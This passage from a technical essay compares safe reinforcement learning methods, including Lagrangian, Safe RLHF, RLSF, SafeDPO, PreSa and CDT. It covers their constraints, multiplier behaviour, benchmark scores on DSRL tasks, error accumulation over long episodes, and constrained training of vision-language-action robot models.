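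The assumptions about the task are fairly easy to check, because one can measure a controller's success or watch a sample of the recordings. It is harder to tell from overall preferences whether people agree about danger, since two people may reject the same run for different reasons. The direct way to check is to ask some of them whether individual runs are safe, but this requires at least a few of the labels that the method was meant to avoid collecting.

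## Comparison with Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning

Most of the controllers so far have been compared with PPO-Lagrangian with true costs, but they don't all solve the same problem. They differ most in what the constraint limits and in the data the algorithm uses to check it. Whether a method has a multiplier isn't very informative, because PreSa's training alternates between a policy and a multiplier much as PPO-Lagrangian's does.

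### What each method limits

Lagrangian methods limit the policy's expected total cost. Safe RLHF and RLSF apply this limit to a learned cost, and NPGPD-HF applies it to a cost estimated from votes. SafeDPO instead bans every unsafe response. PreSa requires the policy's scores to assign a high average probability to the safety labels of recorded segments. In the driving example, the limit on average cost allowed one trip in three to be reckless, while SafeDPO's ban allowed none. PreSa's constraint allowed almost none, but it made the driver crawl on two trips in five.

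| Method | Limit on | Multiplier reacts to | To change the budget | Severity | Main computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian, true costs | average cost | true cost of fresh runs | retrain | size of each cost | many simulator runs |
| Safe RLHF | average learned cost | learned cost of fresh answers | shift the threshold, retrain | mostly the order of harms | sampling, six large networks |
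| RLSF | average learned cost | learned cost of fresh runs | retrain, keep the labels | number of unsafe steps | many simulator runs, a classifier |
| SafeDPO | every response | (no multiplier) | relabel, retrain | none | two large networks, no sampling |
| PreSa | average label probability | recorded segments and their labels | relabel, retrain | none | two small networks, no runs |

A limit on average cost makes sense for harms that add up and that people would trade for performance, such as wear on a robot's joints. For collisions, most people would probably want something closer to a ban.

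### What the multiplier reacts to

Suppose a driving policy starts to take a roundabout too fast during training. With PPO-Lagrangian, the next batch of runs includes the roundabout, so the average cost rises, and the multiplier rises if that average now exceeds the budget. Safe RLHF and RLSF respond the same way, except that a learned model supplies the cost.

Safe RLHF, however, doesn't collect new labels within a round, so the cost model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the answers that model was trained on. If the policy finds harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, the average cost falls, and so does the multiplier. Liu and colleagues, who designed NPGPD-HF, list three weaknesses of learned reward and cost models: this shift, overfitting, and the chance that both models have the wrong form. RLSF is better protected because it collects new labels when the policy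 reaches new states. NPGPD-HF collects human judgements on every new run, which is why it needs so many.

PreSa's multiplier depends only on recorded segments and their human labels. It can settle once the policy's scores separate the safe recordings from the unsafe ones, regardless of what the policy would do at the roundabout. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that good performance on a static dataset doesn't guarantee safety in the states that the trained policy reaches, and their second lemma doesn't provide that guarantee.

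With $\beta = 1$, the driver who chooses "fast" or "slow" at each of 64 steps met PreSa's constraint while driving fast on 47.7% of steps, at nearly twice the budget. If evaluators labelled new segments of its driving, almost all the labels would be "unsafe", but the policy's scores would give those labels a probability of only about one half. Adding enough of these segments to the dataset would pull the average below 0.95, and the multiplier would start to rise again. PreSa's constraint therefore fails to respond to the policy's behaviour because of the data, not the multiplier. Even with fresh data, the constraint wouldn't measure how far over budget the driver was.

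Every offline method has a version of this problem, including Lagrangian ones. The Lagrangian methods BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag learn from recorded costs to predict the current policy's total cost, and adjust the multiplier accordingly. They at least estimate the right quantity. But as Liu and colleagues explain in the DSRL benchmark paper, a prediction that is too low makes the penalty negligible and the policy risky, and one that is too high makes the policy needlessly cautious. They add that small biases rarely matter in ordinary offline learning. A likely reason is that adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change which action is best. With a budget, however, the same shift can move a policy's predicted cost from one side of the limit to the other. This is the missing zero point problem again, and it arises here even though the true cost of every recorded step is known.

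Fresh runs also have a drawback, since the car has to take the roundabout too fast before anyone can learn that this is dangerous. The car therefore needs a simulator for training, whereas a chatbot can produce harmful text in training without hurting anyone.

### Budgets, severity and computation

With a known cost function, changing the budget only requires changing one number and retraining. The same is true of RLSF's learned cost, because evaluators mark a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, whatever the budget. One can also shift the threshold in Safe RLHF, but its learned cost measures distance from the limit in units of the annotators' disagreement, so it is hard to say which threshold would correspond to twice as much harm.

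PreSa's labels depend on the budget. When Gong and colleagues raised BallRun's budget from 10 to 40, 3,965 of the 20,000 labels changed from unsafe to safe. A script recomputed the labels, but a human evaluator would have had to recheck all 15,955 segments labeled unsafe, since nobody can tell in advance which ones have become acceptable. SafeDPO has the same problem if the standard for a safe answer changes.

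The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is the most flexible method here because it takes the cost target as an input, so users can change the target without retraining. In 2023, Liu and colleagues wrote that only sequence models of this kind could adapt effectively to new limits.

Lagrangian methods also use severity most fully, provided that someone can supply it. If a crash has a cost of 40 and a brief lane departure has a cost of 1, the average cost reflects the difference. SafeDPO and PreSa treat both as "unsafe". RLSF gives every unsafe step a cost of 1, so the total depends on duration rather than severity, and ten steps just over the lane marking count ten times as much as a one-step crash. Rankings of harm, as in Safe RLHF, put the crash above the lane departure but don't determine how far above.

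SafeDPO's lower compute requirements were a strong reason to prefer it to Safe RLHF, but compute is a much weaker reason to avoid Lagrangian methods for small controllers. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) used about 57,000 CPU core-hours for 2,480 training runs, or about 23 per run. In the DSRL benchmark, every offline method except CDT ran on CPUs, and the longest experiment took about a day.

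Interaction is the scarcer resource. Spoor and colleagues compared ways of updating the multiplier in runs of 35 million steps each. At ten steps a second, a real robot would need about 40 days for one run and would violate its constraints along the way. PreSa needs no interaction during training.

### PreSa beside offline Lagrangian methods

Gong and colleagues present PreSa as a way to avoid conventional constrained reinforcement learning, but they don't test it against a Lagrangian method that learns from costs. Their main baseline, an adapted version of Safe RLHF, relies on CDT, a sequence model with no Lagrange multiplier.

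The DSRL benchmark paper includes scores for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag on the same 38 tasks. Each builds on an offline method that learns to predict total reward and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, where such predictions are more reliable. BCQ chooses among actions generated by a model of the data, and BEAR penalises policies whose actions the data doesn't cover. The Lagrangian versions add a prediction of total cost and a multiplier updated by the PID method of Stooke and colleagues. Each cell gives the average normalised reward, then average normalised cost.

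| Method | Learns from | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCQ-Lag | true rewards and costs | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 of 38 |
| BEAR-Lag | true rewards and costs | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 of 38 |
| PreSa | preferences and labels | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 of 38 |

PreSa is much safer than either BCQ-Lag or BEAR-Lag, although it had less information. BCQ-Lag earned more reward in every suite, but its cost was two to three times the limit. Its SafetyGym average includes a cost of 18.2 on HalfCheetah, a running task, but would still be 2.5 without that task. BEAR-Lag met the limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its car hardly drove.

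On the eight tasks where BCQ-Lag met the limit, PreSa met it too. BCQ-Lag earned more reward on six of them, the two methods tied on Walker2d, and PreSa was slightly ahead on CarRun. PreSa's advantage is therefore that it produces a safe policy much more often, though with somewhat less reward.

These scores come from two papers, which limits what one can conclude from them. Both papers use the same recordings, the same three budgets per suite, three random seeds and the same normalisation, and Gong and colleagues report the same CDT averages as the DSRL paper. But Liu and colleagues used one set of multiplier gains for every task, while Gong and colleagues chose several of PreSa's settings separately for each suite. PreSa's safety depends heavily on those settings, and BCQ-Lag might also improve with similar tuning. The baselines are 2023 implementations, and nobody has run all three methods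 in the same code.

The comparison doesn't show that multipliers work badly, either. Four of the seven online algorithms in the library used to make most of the DSRL recordings use a Lagrange multiplier. With well-chosen settings, these algorithms were safe on most tasks. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are more likely weak because they have to predict cost from fixed data, which Liu and colleagues call the key challenge for such methods.

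### Whether errors accumulate over long tasks

The main argument for learning a policy directly is that errors in a learned reward or cost add up over a long episode. On a 500-step task with a cost budget of 10, the policy can incur an average cost of 0.02 per step. If a cost model's estimates are 0.01 too low at every step, its total for the episode is 5 too low, which is half the budget. A model that scores a chatbot's whole answer makes only one estimate, so there are no per-step errors to add up.

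If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the total for one run is off by about 2.2, and averaging over many runs removes most of that. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, and training tends to make errors systematic because the policy moves towards states and actions whose cost the model underestimates.

Learning the policy directly removes the cost model but doesn't shorten the task. If a policy has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that leads it into unfamiliar states, it will make at least one such mistake in about 99% of 500-step runs.

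The comparison between PreSa and adapted Safe RLHF doesn't show how much accumulation matters, because the two methods also differ in several other ways. Adapted Safe RLHF uses learned reward and cost models, a transformer that takes past steps as input, a cost target in place of a constraint, and harm rankings. PreSa uses none of these, and it starts from a policy that imitates the data. The methods compared in the study with human judges differ in most of the same ways.

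A cleaner comparison keeps CDT fixed and replaces the true rewards and costs with learned ones. This raised CDT's average cost by 43% to 60%, depending on the suite. But the comparison doesn't show that the effect grows with task length, or separate errors in the learned reward from errors in the learned cost.

The published scores hint at the effect of episode length. Liu and colleagues note that the Circle tasks are almost identical in SafetyGym and BulletGym, except that SafetyGym has longer episodes and shorter simulation steps. The table gives the car's normalised costs on these tasks.

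| Method | BulletGym (shorter) | SafetyGym, level 1 | SafetyGym, level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, true rewards and costs | 0.95 | 1.73 | 2.53 |
| Adapted Safe RLHF (CDT, learned) | 0.84 | 3.53 | 3.91 |
| BCQ-Lag, true rewards and costs | 1.89 | 5.25 | 6.58 |
| PreSa | 0.91 | 2.86 | 0.22 |

Learned signals made no real difference on the shorter task but raised CDT's cost by 104% and 55% on the longer ones, as expected if errors accumulate. But CDT and BCQ-Lag also did much worse on the longer tasks with true costs, so length causes problems unrelated to learned models. PreSa also had trouble on one of the longer tasks, where it exceeded the limit and earned less than the worst recorded run. This is weak evidence at best, because there are only three tasks and the two suites use different budgets.

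BCQ-Lag's overall results also suggest that learned rewards and costs aren't the main obstacle. It had the true cost of every recorded step, yet its average cost was higher than adapted Safe RLHF's in all three suites. The choice of policy optimiser apparently matters at least as much as whether the costs are learned.

Learned costs can also work on long tasks when training is online, as RLSF's did on Walker2d. The ideal learned cost that Chirra and colleagues analyse errs only towards caution, so accumulated errors would make the policy too cautious rather than unsafe.

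To isolate accumulation, one would vary task length while keeping the optimiser, the budget per step and the accuracy of the cost model fixed, then compare true with learned costs at each length. None of these experiments did that, although Gong and colleagues varied the length of the labelled segments, but not of the tasks.

### Unstable multipliers and their remedies

Online Lagrangian methods can suffer from an oscillating multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the multiplier reacts too slowly, the policy violates its constraint for a long time, and if it reacts too strongly, the policy becomes over-cautious. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives a similar warning about the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Theory favours slow changes, since the classic convergence proof assumes that the policy has nearly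 settled before each change in the multiplier, but a policy that is already violating its constraint needs a fast change.

The two extra terms in the PID update of Stooke and colleagues damp the oscillation, but they also add settings to tune, as *CSPO* notes. Spoor and colleagues found no consistent gain from the PID update. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map how much return each level of cost allows, then compared the ordinary update with a PID update at different cost limits.

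On four navigation tasks with a limit of 10, the ordinary update met the limit on all four and the PID update on only one. With a limit of 25, the PID update met it on three tasks and the ordinary update on one, though its three violations were small (25.4, 25.5 and 26.7). Which method looks better therefore depends on the limit the researchers choose.

This tested only part of the PID method, because Spoor and colleagues set the gain on the rate of change to zero and the other two gains to only 0.0001. On one task, Goal, the PID update ended with a cost of 27.5 against the limit of 10. At that level of violation, the accumulated term raises the multiplier by about 0.002 per update, which may have been too slow.

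In the same experiments, the return lost by tightening the safety limit varied greatly between tasks. With the ordinary update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return on Goal from 22.8 to 6.6, while the return on Circle stayed at about 42. Even the best fixed multiplier from the map often missed its target. At a limit of 10, it stayed below half the limit on Circle and exceeded the limit on two other tasks.

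Newer remedies use more advanced controllers to update the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses active disturbance rejection control, an engineering method that estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. It oscillated less in simulation, but the researchers leave tests on real robots to future work.

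Another line of work gives each state its own multiplier, so the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the oscillation worse if a neural network produces the multipliers, partly because the network can spread a high penalty from a hazard to nearby safe states. The paper's remedy builds on the augmented Lagrangian, which in its standard form also penalises the square of the gap between cost and budget. In the toy case, this extra term breaks the tie between A and B at the optimal multiplier. The mixture that uses the budget exactly becomes the single best policy, so training can settle on it.

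Oscillation is less of a problem when the agent can act in the environment. If the cost swings around the budget, one can save the policy at several points and keep one whose measured cost is low enough, perhaps at some loss of reward. With PreSa, one can't use the recorded segments to make that choice, because the label probability doesn't measure what the policy does. SafeDPO and CDT don't use a multiplier, so they avoid this source of oscillation.

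### Lagrangian training of large robot models

Some of the clearest recent successes of Lagrangian training involve vision-language-action models, which produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Safe RLHF, fine-tune such a model under safety constraints. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the objective as the usual one of maximising task return, with a separate budget for each kind of safety cost.

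*SafeVLA* derives its costs from explicit rules about what counts as unsafe. It also generates scenes that provoke unsafe behaviour, with blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment. On long tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, it reduced the total safety cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, the strongest earlier method, and raised the success rate by 3.85%. The constraint apparently didn't reduce performance, perhaps because a robot that avoids collisions also finishes more tasks.

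These results show that a budget and a multiplier can work for a large model over long tasks. The experiments don't test learning from people, since written rules supply the costs. In principle, a cost function learned from safety labels, as in RLSF, could replace the rules, because the robot already collects fresh runs during training.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises *SafeVLA* for the usual weaknesses of Lagrangian methods, namely an oscillating multiplier, sensitivity to settings and a limit that applies only to the average cost. Its alternative learns from which states the robot can still stay safe, and uses this to control when training pursues the reward. The aim is closer to SafeDPO's ban on unsafe responses than to a cost budget, but it applies to states instead of responses.

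*VLSA* (2025) objects that retraining a large model takes a lot of computation and that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft penalty. It instead adds a training-free layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot acts. The second objection only partly applies to *SafeVLA*, which adjusts its penalty to meet a budget, but individual runs can still be unsafe because the budget limits only the average. The layer in *VLSA* also needs constraints that someone can write down, which is often impossible for behaviour that people can recognise as unsafe only when they see it.

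*SafeDojo* (2026) moves constrained training into a learned video model that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action. It estimates task progress from the predicted frames and collision risk from the model's internal representation. The robot can make its mistakes in predicted scenes, which removes much of the danger of online training. But the rewards, costs and scenes are all learned, so if errors accumulate over long tasks, they should be easiest to measure here.
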